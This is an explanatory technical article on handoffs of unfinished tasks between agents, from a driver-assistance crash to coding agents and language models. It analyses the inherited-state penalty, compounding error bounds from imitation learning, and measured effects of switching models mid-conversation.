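# Taking Over Mid-Task: Inherited States, Compounding Error and When a Handoff Makes Things Worse

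## What changes hands when control passes mid-task

A handoff happens when one agent passes control of an unfinished task to another. For example, driving software may return control to a person in the middle of a trip, an expensive language model may replace a cheap one halfway through a programming job, or an operator may take over a robot arm that has got stuck. The agent that gives up control is the *sender*, and the agent that takes over, whether machine or person, is the *receiver*. A handoff differs from an ordinary start because the receiver begins in a situation that somebody else made. It may never have practised in a similar situation and may have little information about how this one came about.

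*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2022 crash that followed a bad handoff from software to driver. The car was on a highway in the evening with "Level 2" assistance, in which software steers and controls the speed while the driver must keep watching the road. The software took the car off the main lane onto a curved exit ramp at 111 km/h and did not slow down. The steering automation switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before the impact, and the rest of the system switched off 0.65 seconds later, as the car was leaving its lane. The driver braked and steered 0.75 seconds before the impact, so for 1.65 seconds, or roughly 50 metres, neither the software nor the driver had steered. The car was doing 104 km/h when the driver reacted and 87 km/h when it hit the guardrail.

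Here the software was the sender and the driver was the receiver. The *state* is everything about the world or the work that matters for what happens next. For the car, that includes its speed, heading and place in the lane, and the shape of the ramp ahead. The *inherited state* is the state when the receiver takes over, in this case a car outside its lane with a guardrail less than a second away. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The driver also follows a policy, although nobody could write it down. One run of a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions, and the number of steps is the *horizon*, $T$. A step might be a tenth of a second for a car, and one command or one edit for a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands).

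A policy does not always pass through the same states, because the road, the sensors and sometimes the policy itself introduce chance. Its *state distribution* is how often it visits each state. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen every earlier action. A driver who steers into a tight ramp himself will usually have braked first, so 111 km/h in the bend is presumably rare in his distribution, even though the software's policy led straight to it.

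Machine-learning papers of the 2010s, such as *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (2019), call the same two roles the "roll-in" policy, which brings the run to some state, and the "roll-out" policy, which finishes it. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) warns that rolling in with an expert makes the state distribution "unrealistically good" for a learner that will later have to roll in by itself.

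### State, record and readiness

The bad state was only part of the trouble for the driver on the ramp. A receiver may also not know what the sender did, and may not be ready to act at all.

*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) includes the environment, the visible history and the number of actions remaining in the state that the receiver inherits. Counting the remaining actions makes sense because an agent with two left cannot finish a job that needs five, however good the work so far. The history deserves separate treatment, though, because a sender can pass on the same work with a more or less complete account of it. This account, called the *record*, can be the full log of the sender's steps, a summary, or nothing.

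In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) varied only the record passed to the receiver. They interrupted a coding agent, froze the files, and let another agent continue from identical copies. When the receiver was the same model as the sender, it needed a median of 99 logged actions and observations with the files alone and 41 with the full log. It solved 46.4% of the tasks with the files alone and 52.5% with the log. So the missing record mostly added work, as the receiver had to find out what the sender had already changed and tested. The form of the record matters as well as its length. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 44.7% of the continuation tasks when given the last stretch of the sender's transcript, and in 52.1% when given an equally long, organised statement of facts, commitments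 and open work.

Readiness is what the receiver must have in place internally before it can act well. Some automatic controllers keep a running sum of past errors, and a controller that has sat idle starts with a sum that is empty or out of date. For a driver, readiness is mostly attention. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, put people in a simulated bend of 80 m radius and made the automation drift off course without any alert. For the same failure, drivers who also had to listen for target letters took over with about 0.1 seconds less to spare before the lane edge. They also steered about 12% less strongly than drivers without that task would have in the same situation at takeover. The 0.1-second difference is small compared with the effect of the state, since each further second the failure allowed added about 0.36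 seconds of margin.

A driver whose hands are back on the wheel may not yet be in control of the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, ends the takeover time at the first conscious steering or braking, not at the first visible movement back to the controls. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* describes drivers passing through a stage of no control and then a stage of overshoot before their steering settles. A car may not leave enough time for these stages. When Li and colleagues drove two assisted cars into bends on a test track, the lane-departure warnings came between 0.47 and 0.79 seconds before the car left its lane, and the steering assistance switched off as soon as the warning came. Earlier research that they cite puts the average reaction time to a takeover request at about 2.7 seconds.

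### The cost of a run with one handoff

Suppose that every step has a cost, such as an error, a repair or a sum of money. Let $C_A(s)$ be the expected cost of the next step when the sender $A$ acts in state $s$. Let $V_B(s)$ be the *remaining cost* for the receiver $B$, the expected cost from $s$ to the end of the task if $B$ does everything from there. If $A$ acts for the first $k$ steps and $B$ for the rest, the expected total is

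$$J(A \to_k B) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_A^t}\left[C_A(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_A^{k+1}}\left[V_B(s)\right].$$

The sum is the cost of the sender's steps. The last term is the receiver's cost for the rest of the task, averaged over the states in which the sender leaves the task after $k$ steps. The moments on the ramp when nobody steered count as the sender's last steps, with "do nothing" as the action.

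The sender affects both terms, and improving one can worsen the other. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) analyses a two-phase task in which one goal earns more in the first phase and another leads to a better starting state for the second. The goal that earns less in the first phase is better whenever its discounted gain in the second exceeds that loss. This follows from arithmetic, and a chess experiment illustrates it. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired a strong engine with a weak one that imitates players at about the 20th percentile, and tossed a coin before each move to decide which of the two would make it. An engine that took its weak partner into account scored 66.5% against a team led by Leela, a superhuman engine, with the same kind of partner. In ordinary chess against Leela, it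 scored 14.0%. Leela plays better moves, but the weak partner often cannot follow them up.

The identity also gives the price of waiting. If the handoff comes after step $k$ instead of after step $k-1$, the total changes by the cost of letting the sender take that one step, with the receiver finishing the run either way:

$$J(A \to_k B) - J(A \to_{k-1} B) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_A^k}\left[Q_B(s,A) - V_B(s)\right],$$

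where $Q_B(s,A)$ is the expected cost when $A$ acts once in $s$ and $B$ does the rest. Adding these differences up from the first step to the last gives the whole gap between a run by $A$ alone and a run by $B$ alone. This is the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces to work by Howard in 1960 and by Kakade and Langford in 2002. It compares two policies using the states of only one of them.

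### The inherited-state penalty

How much of the receiver's remaining cost comes from having to start where the sender stopped? The natural yardstick is the same receiver at the same point of the task, in states that it would have reached by itself. The *inherited-state penalty* is the difference:

$$P_k = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_A^{k+1}}\left[V_B(s)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_B^{k+1}}\left[V_B(s)\right].$$

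This definition does not require $P_k$ to be positive. If the sender is better than the receiver at the opening part of the task, the receiver will take over further along, or in a tidier position, than it would have reached alone.

Liu and Qian found both positive and negative handoff penalties in one experiment, where the penalty is the drop in a model's success rate when it continues another model's work instead of its own. They gave 180 travel-planning tasks to two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter language model, one trained on demonstrations and the other trained further by trial and reward. One version gathered the information, and just before its final step either version could take over and deliver the plan. The reward-trained version succeeded in 58.9% of the tasks when it continued its own work and in 29.4% when it continued the other's, a penalty of 29.5 points. The demonstration-trained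 version succeeded in 20.0% from its own work and in 38.9% from the reward-trained version's, a penalty of minus 18.9 points. A training method called *VH-GPO* (2026) uses handoffs that help the model taking over. A teacher model acts for a while in a student's run, then returns control at the earliest tested state from which the student has succeeded in fresh attempts.

A measured handoff penalty is an average, so a few hopeless states can account for most of it. It also tends to grow with the number of steps left, since one mistake can lead to states where further mistakes are more likely. Experiments that compare a handed-over run with the receiver's own run usually change both the state and the log of earlier work. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately in coding tasks. The stronger of two GPT-5.6 models solved 83.7% of the tasks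 from the start, 67.5% when it took over the weaker model's edited files with the full log, and 79.7% with the files but no log. Of the 16.2 points lost, about 4 were due to the files and 12 to the log. For a pair of Claude models, about 7 points were due to the files and 3 to the log, so neither effect is negligible in general.

### Three comparisons

Whether a handoff made things worse depends on what it is compared with. There are three possible baselines, and the penalty plays a different role in each comparison. $G_A$ and $G_B$ denote the expected cost of the first $k$ steps when taken by the sender and the receiver, respectively.

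The handoff has a total cost $G_A - G_B + P_k$ higher than a run in which the receiver acts from the start, where $P_k$ is the full penalty. This comparison is useful for choosing an agent before the task begins, but by step $k$ it is too late to have the receiver act from the start.

When we compare the handoff with letting the sender continue, the first $k$ steps cancel, leaving the average of $V_B(s) - V_A(s)$ over the sender's states. The handoff therefore helps if the receiver does better than the sender, on average, from those states. The penalty drops out because how much better the receiver would have done from its own states doesn't affect this comparison.

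In a *restart*, the receiver discards the sender's work and begins again. The sender's effort is already spent, and the receiver must now take the first $k$ steps itself. Undoing what the sender did may also take some effort, $D$. If there is time for a whole new run, the handoff is worse than the restart by $P_k - G_B - D$. Keeping the sender's work is therefore better as long as the penalty is smaller than the combined effort of undoing and redoing that work.

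Suppose a ten-step task allows a handoff after step four. The sender incurs a loss of 2 on the first four steps and will incur 12 on the other six if it carries on. If the receiver did the whole task, it would incur a loss of 1 on the first four steps and 2 on the last six, but starting from the sender's states, it incurs 7 on those last six.

| Course of action | First four steps by the sender | Everything after | Total |
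|---|---|---|---|
| Sender carries on | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Handoff after step four | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Restart, nothing to undo | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Restart, undoing costs 6 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Receiver from the start | none | 3 | 3 |

The penalty of 5 more than triples the receiver's remaining cost, and the total cost with the handoff is three times what it would have been if the receiver had done the whole task. Handing over at step four is still right if a restart is impossible or if clearing the way for one costs more than 4, because the sender would do worse than the receiver. If the sender's last six steps cost 6 instead of 12, the handoff becomes a mistake even though the penalty is still 5, because carrying on would bring the total to 8, compared with 9 for the handoff. A usable decision rule needs these remaining costs, which are harder to know in practice than in a worked example.

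In Ganz and colleagues' runs with a pair of Claude models, whether the handoff helped depends on what it is compared with. The weaker model alone solved 60.7% of the tasks, and handing off to the stronger one with the full log raised that to 69.2%, but the stronger model working from the start solved 79.2%. A restart would have reached the same 79.2% for $0.90 a task, including the abandoned work, compared with $1.61 for the handoff. The restart's success rate assumes that the stronger model gets the original files back untouched and then performs as it always does, which is reasonable for code in a repository.

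Restarting the task is often not an option. *Do Not Restart* (2026) deals with agents whose tools have lasting outside effects, and gives the example of an invoice task handed over after the payment has been made. An agent that started again might pay twice, so the receiver has to treat the payment as final and finish the remaining steps. In the 2022 ramp crash, there was nothing to restart, and the software had already switched itself off. The driver took over in a situation he probably would not have got into by himself. It was far too late to avoid the guardrail, but his braking still slowed the car from 104 km/h to 87 km/h before it hit.

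## How error grows when the receiver starts in unfamiliar states

The driver on the exit ramp had probably never practised steering a car that was already leaving its lane at more than 100 km/h. An agent that is very reliable in familiar situations can still act badly in unfamiliar ones. The damage depends on how many steps remain and whether the agent can recover. The clearest analysis comes from *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to act from an expert's recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains a policy to choose the expert's action in each recorded state.

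Research on imitation learning is mostly about one agent acting alone, but its calculations of how error grows also apply to handoffs. A receiver that a sender has left in an unfamiliar state is in much the same position as a policy that got there through its own mistake.

### Why a low error rate guarantees nothing elsewhere

Developers usually check a cloned policy on demonstrations that they kept out of training. Write $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy and $\pi$ for the learner's. The error rate $e$ is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits:

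$$e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}^t}\left[\pi(s) \neq \pi^*(s)\right].$$

A state that the expert never visits has no weight in this average, so the policy could do anything there without changing $e$. Rare states have almost no weight. Suppose a policy always errs in one kind of state, which makes up 0.1% of the demonstrations, and never errs anywhere else. Its error rate on the demonstrations is 0.1%. If a sender leaves the policy in that kind of state in 20% of handoffs, its error rate on the first step afterward is 20%, or 200 times the tested figure. More testing on the expert's demonstrations would not reveal the problem.

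In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) express this as a ratio. If no state is more than $C$ times as frequent in the learner's own runs as in the expert's, the learner's error rate on its own runs is at most $Ce$. In the example above, $C$ is 200. If the learner reaches a state that never occurs in the expert's runs, no finite $C$ exists and the bound gives no information. A policy that learned from its own practice runs has the same limitation, because its test results cover only the states those runs reached.

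Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a program that learned to steer in a racing video game from screen images and a human player's steering angles. A linear formula predicted the angles well, and its errors on unseen recordings were close to its errors in training. But the program left the track three or four times a lap, and training it on more recordings did not fix this. Whenever it steered a little differently from the human, the car moved away from the middle of the road. The images then looked unlike most of the training data, so the next steering angle was more likely to be wrong, and the car drifted further out. DAgger, a training method that collects the expert's corrections in states the learner itself has reached, used the same number of examples and reduced the number of times the car left the track to nearly zero. The linear formula was therefore good enough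 for the task, and the problem was the set of states it had been trained on.

A policy's inputs can create this loop. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to stop at a yellow light and receives its own previous action as an input. In the demonstrations, braking nearly always follows braking, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. But once the car brakes by mistake, that action becomes an input and makes the car more likely to brake again.

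### From one mistake to a quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the extra loss of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the number of steps, but no faster. The proof assumes only that the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Let $e_t$ be the learner's error probability in the states that the expert visits at step $t$, and let $e$ be the average of $e_1, \dots, e_T$.

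1. Start the expert and the learner in the same state and let chance treat them alike. Until their actions first differ, they pass through the same states and pay the same costs.
2. For the first difference to come at step $t$, the learner must err in a state that the expert reaches at step $t$. The probability of that is at most $e_t$.
3. Assume the worst from then on. The learner pays 1 more than the expert on every remaining step, which makes $T-t+1$ steps with the current one included.
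4. Multiply each probability by its worst cost and add up.

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; T e_1 + (T-1) e_2 + \dots + e_T \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2 e.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil. If the error probability is the same at every step, the middle expression is $eT(T+1)/2$, about half of the final bound. The full $T^2e$ arises when all the errors fall on the first step, because the learner then errs there with probability $Te$ and each error spoils all $T$ steps. Ross and colleagues quote an example from the 2010 paper whose cost is exactly $(1-eT)J(\pi^*) + T^2e$, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

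The growth cannot stay quadratic for ever, because the total loss over $T$ steps is at most $T$. Once $eT$ approaches 1, most runs contain a mistake and the loss levels off towards that maximum. Bagnell also points out that $T$ is best read as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can go on doing damage. If a coding task has 500 steps but a test catches every mistake within ten, the effective horizon is closer to ten.

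### A run of 100 steps

Take $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, and suppose that a correct action costs nothing. After a mistake there is no way back, so the mistaken step and every later step cost 1. Step $t$ is free only if the first $t$ actions were all correct, which has probability $0.999^t$. The expected cost of the run is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-e)^t\right] = T - \frac{(1-e)\left[1-(1-e)^T\right]}{e} = 100 - 95.1 = 4.9.$$

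In a run of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.001 per step, the chance of at least one mistake is 9.5%. Without recovery, a run with a mistake loses about 51 steps on average, so the expected loss across all runs is about 5 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected loss would be $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$ steps, about a fiftieth as much. In a run of 200 steps, the expected loss would be 18.8 steps without recovery and 0.2 with it. Doubling the length therefore almost quadruples the loss without recovery but only doubles it with recovery.

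Ross and colleagues cite a formula from Kääriäinen's 2006 work that offers a check from a different setting. It gives the expected number of errors when a program predicts a sequence one item at a time and uses its own last prediction as input. For $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the result is 4.7, slightly below 4.9. The small difference would make sense if a second error sometimes undid the first.

Now let a sender hand over at step 50, leaving 50 steps for the receiver. The receiver has the same error rate of 0.001 in familiar states, but in 20% of handoffs it starts in an unfamiliar state from which it cannot recover. From a familiar start it would expect to pay 1.3. With the handoff it pays

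$$0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 1.25 = 11.0.$$

Most of the increase comes from the one handoff in five that starts in an unfamiliar state. But the comparison with 1.3 slightly overstates the sender's effect, because the receiver working alone would sometimes have gone wrong before step 50 too. It would have been in an unfamiliar state by then in 4.9% of runs, and its average cost over the last 50 steps would have been 3.6. The inherited-state penalty, as defined in the previous section, is therefore 11.0 − 3.6 = 7.4.

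The assumption that there is never a way back is severe, and relaxing it changes the result a good deal. Suppose that after each bad step the agent returns to familiar ground with probability $r$. The chance $p_t$ that step $t$ is bad then follows

$$p_{t+1} = e + (1-e)(1-r)\,p_t,$$

with $p_1 = e$ from a familiar start and $p_1 = 1$ from an unfamiliar one. Adding up these chances over the steps gives the expected cost.

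| Chance of getting back after a bad step | Whole run of 100 steps | Last 50 steps, familiar start | Last 50 steps, 20% unfamiliar starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 1.3 | 11.0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Certain | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Even a 10% chance of recovery at each step removes more than three quarters of the receiver's cost after the handoff. Unfamiliar starts still multiply the receiver's cost by at least five in every row, but when recovery is certain, the difference is only a fifth of a step.

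### Recoverability

Ross and colleagues turned the chance of a way back into a general bound. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. In the notation of the previous section, $Q_{\pi^*}(s,a) - V_{\pi^*}(s) \le u$ for every action $a$ in every state $s$ that the learner reaches. A small $u$ means that the task is highly *recoverable*. If the learner's error rate is $e$ on the states of its own runs, then

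$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uTe.$$

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time, as in the performance difference lemma. Each replacement adds at most $u$, and only when the two agents differ. They differ on an expected $Te$ steps, which gives the bound.

How fast the bound grows now depends on how $u$ changes with the task length $T$. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ stays fixed and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. In the middle row of the table, a mistake leads to ten bad steps on average, however well the agent acts afterwards, so $u = 10$ and the bound is $10 \times 100 \times 0.001 = 1$, close to the exact figure of 0.90.

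The two bounds use different error rates. The rate in $T^2e$ is measured in the expert's states, where demonstrations are available, while the rate in $uTe$ is measured in the learner's own states, including those it reaches by mistake. A cloned policy may have a low error rate in the expert's states and a high one in its own, in which case recoverability helps it little.

Spencer and colleagues show this with three small example problems. The agent incurs a penalty of 1 in every state except one. The expert takes action $a_1$ in that penalty-free state and would take $a_2$ anywhere else. In the easiest problem, an agent outside the penalty-free state can return with a single correct action. But the expert never leaves that state, so it never demonstrates $a_2$. A cloned policy that strays may keep choosing $a_1$ until the run ends, and its extra penalty can still grow like $T^2e$. A learner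 that receives the expert's corrections in the states it reaches itself learns how to return, which keeps the penalty near $Te$.

In the next problem, recovering from a mistake takes $k$ steps, so even the corrected learner's total error grows like $kTe$. Where recovery is impossible, every method can end up at $T^2e$, because knowing the right action no longer helps. A state can therefore be recoverable for an expert but not for the agent in control. A receiver's success depends on whether it has learned to recover from the state the sender left.

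Spencer and colleagues also give a bound for demonstrations that contain some of these awkward states. The extra cost is at most the smaller of $TCue$ and $T^2e$, where $C$ is the frequency ratio from above. An expert who occasionally drifts towards the edge of the road and steers back makes $C$ smaller, which gives the learner a better guarantee than an expert who never leaves the middle.

In practice, behaviour cloning often does much better than the quadratic bound. Spencer and colleagues trained policies on 25 demonstrations each for seven standard simulated control tasks, and most came close to the expert. The cloned policy for a two-legged walking robot scored 5,349 on average, compared with 5,496 for the expert, and on a pole-balancing task both scored the maximum of 500. The largest gap was on a four-legged robot, where the cloned policy scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186. They attribute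 these results to the learner's network being able to represent the expert's policy almost exactly, so $e$ was close to zero and there was little error to compound. They consider these tasks too easy to represent real driving or robotics, but the scores still show that a long task doesn't by itself make cloning fail.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

The 2010 example shows that a policy with error rate $e$ can lose $T^2e$, but a sensible learning method might never produce such a policy. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that behaviour cloning makes no errors on that example after a single demonstration. They construct a harder family of tasks in which the learner has some chance at every step of entering a state that none of its $N$ demonstrations contained. It has to guess there, and a wrong guess ruins the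 rest of the run. With $|S|$ possible states, every learning method falls short of the expert by an amount of order $|S|T^2/N$ on some task in the family. The shortfall still grows with $T^2$ if the learner can ask the expert for advice while it practises. If the task is twice as long, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations for the same result.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses a more favourable result, a 2024 proof that the length of the task may do no harm if the learner trains with the *log-loss*. This is the usual training objective for language models, and it rewards a policy for giving high probability to the action that the expert took.

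The expression $T^2e$ treats the error rate $e$ as fixed while the task gets longer, but a longer demonstration also contains more examples. Suppose the expert follows one rule at every step and the learner can represent that rule. Demonstrations of twice the length then give the learner twice as many examples of it, and $e$ falls by roughly half. The chance of any mistake in a run, about $Te$, therefore stays about the same. If the worst possible cost of a run is also fixed, as when a task simply succeeds or fails, the result no longer depends on $T$.

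If each step can cost 1, as in the 100-step example, the expected cost still grows, but only linearly. It rises from 4.9 to 9.7 when the task goes from 100 to 200 steps and $e$ falls from 0.001 to 0.0005. If $e$ had stayed at 0.001, it would have risen to 18.8.

This is consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. In their tasks, the right action in a given state may differ from step to step, so a longer demonstration provides more examples but also adds more to learn. The key question is whether the steps of a long task are similar enough for practice on some to help with the others. That seems plausible for keeping a car in its lane, and less so for a project in which each stage needs a different skill.

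The favourable result also depends on the starting state, because it compares complete runs of the learner and the expert that begin in states from the same distribution. A low probability of going wrong over such a run is weak evidence about a run that begins elsewhere. If the demonstrations never included the kind of state the sender hands over, longer demonstrations of the ordinary task may never include it either.

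### Actions that are never exactly right

The analysis so far counts any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. But a steering angle or the force of a robot's joint can take any value in a range, so a learner will practically never match the expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues show that with $n$ examples, a learner can reduce its average distance from a smooth expert to about $1/n$ and still choose a different action from the expert's every time. Its error rate under the earlier definition is then 1, and the resulting bound of $T^2$ is useless because the total loss over a run cannot exceed $T$.

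The natural repair is to measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's. One would hope that small deviations do little damage, at least in a *stable* system, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this hope can fail. Their tasks are stable when nobody acts and also when the expert acts. If $\varepsilon_n$ is the order of error that a learner can reach on the expert's states with $n$ demonstrations, its error when it acts by itself can be at least a constant times

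$$1.05^{\,T}\,\varepsilon_n,$$

until it reaches a fixed ceiling. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish from the demonstrations alone. Each has its own expert, who keeps that system stable but would make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate neither expert. A policy that follows the demonstrations closely enough must make one of the systems unstable, and in that system each small deviation grows at the next step.

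In a simulation of such a task, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random commands, or none at all, eventually led to smaller errors than any policy they had trained. The random commands did worse at first, but their errors did not build up.

The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone and whose randomness, if they have any, is the same in every state. Other kinds of policy can avoid the error growth it describes. In the simulation, a *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, did better than an ordinary network, and better still when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Behaviour cloning also avoids this growth if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that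 learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in every case.

The researchers constructed these worst cases for the proof, and 1.05 is not an estimate for any real car or robot. But the result shows that stability under the expert's control is not enough to keep error from compounding, because once the learner takes over, the system responds to the learner's actions. When the system is stable under the learner's own control and the policy changes gradually from state to state, the learner's extra cost is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, and the constant does not depend on $T$. Similarly, in the small problems of Spencer and colleagues, a way back helped only the agents that had learned it.

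### The start that a handoff replaces

All these theorems assume that the learner starts where the task normally starts. In the proof of the quadratic bound, the expert and the learner start in the same state. Rajaraman and colleagues and Simchowitz and colleagues likewise each fix one distribution of initial states for both the demonstrations and the learner's later runs. The bound $uTe$ limits the damage from a wrong action only in states that the learner reaches when it acts from the start of the task.

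A handoff after step $k$ replaces that starting distribution with the sender's, $d_A^{k+1}$. One can treat the rest of the task as a new task of $T-k$ steps and apply the theorems again, but the error rate must then be measured on runs that start in the sender's states, not taken from the receiver's record on ordinary runs.

One early training method did produce such data. As Bagnell describes it, a first policy learns the first step. It then takes that step and hands control to the human teacher, whose actions in the resulting states train a second policy for the second step. Each later policy likewise learns from the teacher in states that the earlier policies have produced. The later policies have therefore practised dealing with early mistakes, and the total error stays near $Te$. The method needs a separate policy for each step, which is impractical for a long task. It also prepares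 each policy for only one sequence of predecessors, so a receiver that takes over from a different sender would again be outside its training.

The theorems also describe the start only as a state, so they don't separately account for a missing or misleading record, or for a receiver that needs a few seconds before it can act. Because they give only an upper bound on the damage, they don't show when a sender leaves the receiver better off than it would have been alone, as the reward-trained travel planner did in Liu and Qian's experiment.

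In the 100-step example, starting in unfamiliar states matters far more than the receiver's error rate in familiar states, which is what ordinary training reduces. If the receiver never made a mistake in a familiar state, its expected error after the handoff would fall only from 11 steps to 10, because the unfamiliar starts would remain. Halving its error rate in familiar states would remove about 0.5 steps of error, and lowering the share of unfamiliar starts from 20% to 19% would remove nearly the same amount.

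## Language models continuing text that another model wrote

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it uses all the text so far, called the *context*, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the terms used above, the context is the state, each token is an action, and the model is the policy. Each token the model writes is added to the context. The model has no separate memory of having written a passage. If one model gives the first nine answers in a conversation and another gives the tenth, the second model's context contains the first model's answers where its own would normally be.

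A model that takes over a plain conversation inherits only the text, so the inherited state is the same as the full record. A coding agent that takes over a task also inherits edited files.

An error in the sender's text can mislead the receiver even when the receiver has all the evidence in its context. Suppose the context contains a story about two sisters, and the sender has just answered a question by naming the wrong one. The next question is "Where did she go?" A receiver that takes "she" to mean the sister just named will say where the wrong sister went.

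### Changing the model for one turn

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured what a single switched turn does. They took nine models released by the end of 2025, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and ran every combination of sender and receiver on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. The sender wrote every turn except the last, which the receiver wrote. For a sender $A$ and a receiver $B$, the switch effect is

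$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \text{score}(A \to B) - \text{score}(B \to B),$$

so a positive number means that the receiver scored higher with the sender's earlier turns than with its own.

The first benchmark, CoQA, has ten questions about a passage that stays in the context. Only the last answer is scored, using F1, which measures its word overlap with a reference answer. The switch effect is therefore the inherited-state penalty with its sign reversed. It ranged from −4.5 points, when DeepSeek-V3.2 took over from GPT-5-nano, to +4.2 points, when GPT-5-nano took over from Gemini 3 Flash. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that receivers sometimes treat the earlier answers as settled and stay consistent with them instead of going back to the passage. This explanation fits the scores, but they did not test it directly, for instance by correcting the sender's answers and checking whether the effect disappeared.

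The second benchmark, Multi-IF, has three turns, each adding instructions that a program can check, such as a required keyword or a maximum length. The effects were larger here, ranging from −7.6 points (GPT-5-nano to Claude Haiku 4.5) to +13.1 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5-nano).

Switching models had a statistically significant effect at the 95% level for 16 of the 72 pairs of different models on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. If switching had no effect, about 3.6 pairs would pass that test by chance on each benchmark. The excess is large, but the pairs are not independent, since the eight pairs with the same receiver share a baseline. If a receiver happened to do badly in its own unswitched runs, all eight senders would seem to help it. On Multi-IF, 13 of the 18 significant effects are improvements for two receivers, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

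The Multi-IF score also counts the sender's own turns, so a sender that follows the early instructions well raises the score even if the receiver's last turn is no better than usual. In the notation of the first section, the effect on Multi-IF combines the penalty $P_k$ with the difference between the agents' opening costs, $G_A - G_B$. The two extreme cases suggest that the sender's turns matter a good deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds in 46.5% of the conversations by itself, and so does Sonnet followed by GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano succeeds in 33.3% by itself, and GPT-5-nano followed by Haiku in 35.4%. But the sender's overall strength cannot fully explain the results. Qwen 2.5 72B succeeds in only 34.3% by itself, yet GPT-5-nano reaches 45.5% after Qwen's opening turns, well above either model alone.

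Much of the pattern comes down to which model sends and which receives, more than to the particular pair. Khraishi and colleagues fitted

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \epsilon_{A,B},$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect, $\alpha_A$ is the sender's influence, $\beta_B$ is the receiver's susceptibility and $\epsilon_{A,B}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair. When they predicted each pair from a fit to the others, this model explained 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. It can still miss a particular pair by several points: for GPT-5-nano followed by Haiku on Multi-IF, it predicts −4.6 points instead of −7.6.

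A high $\beta_B$ can reflect a weak baseline, and on Multi-IF weak opening turns, rather than a receiver's skill at using other models' text. GPT-5-nano, which scores lowest on its own, has the highest susceptibility on Multi-IF (+7.8 points), while Sonnet, one of the strongest models, has a clearly negative one (−4.2). Across the two benchmarks, the senders' influences correlated at about 0.6 and the receivers' susceptibilities at only about 0.2. Nine models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the low one for receivers gives little reason to expect a model that copes well on one task to cope well on another.

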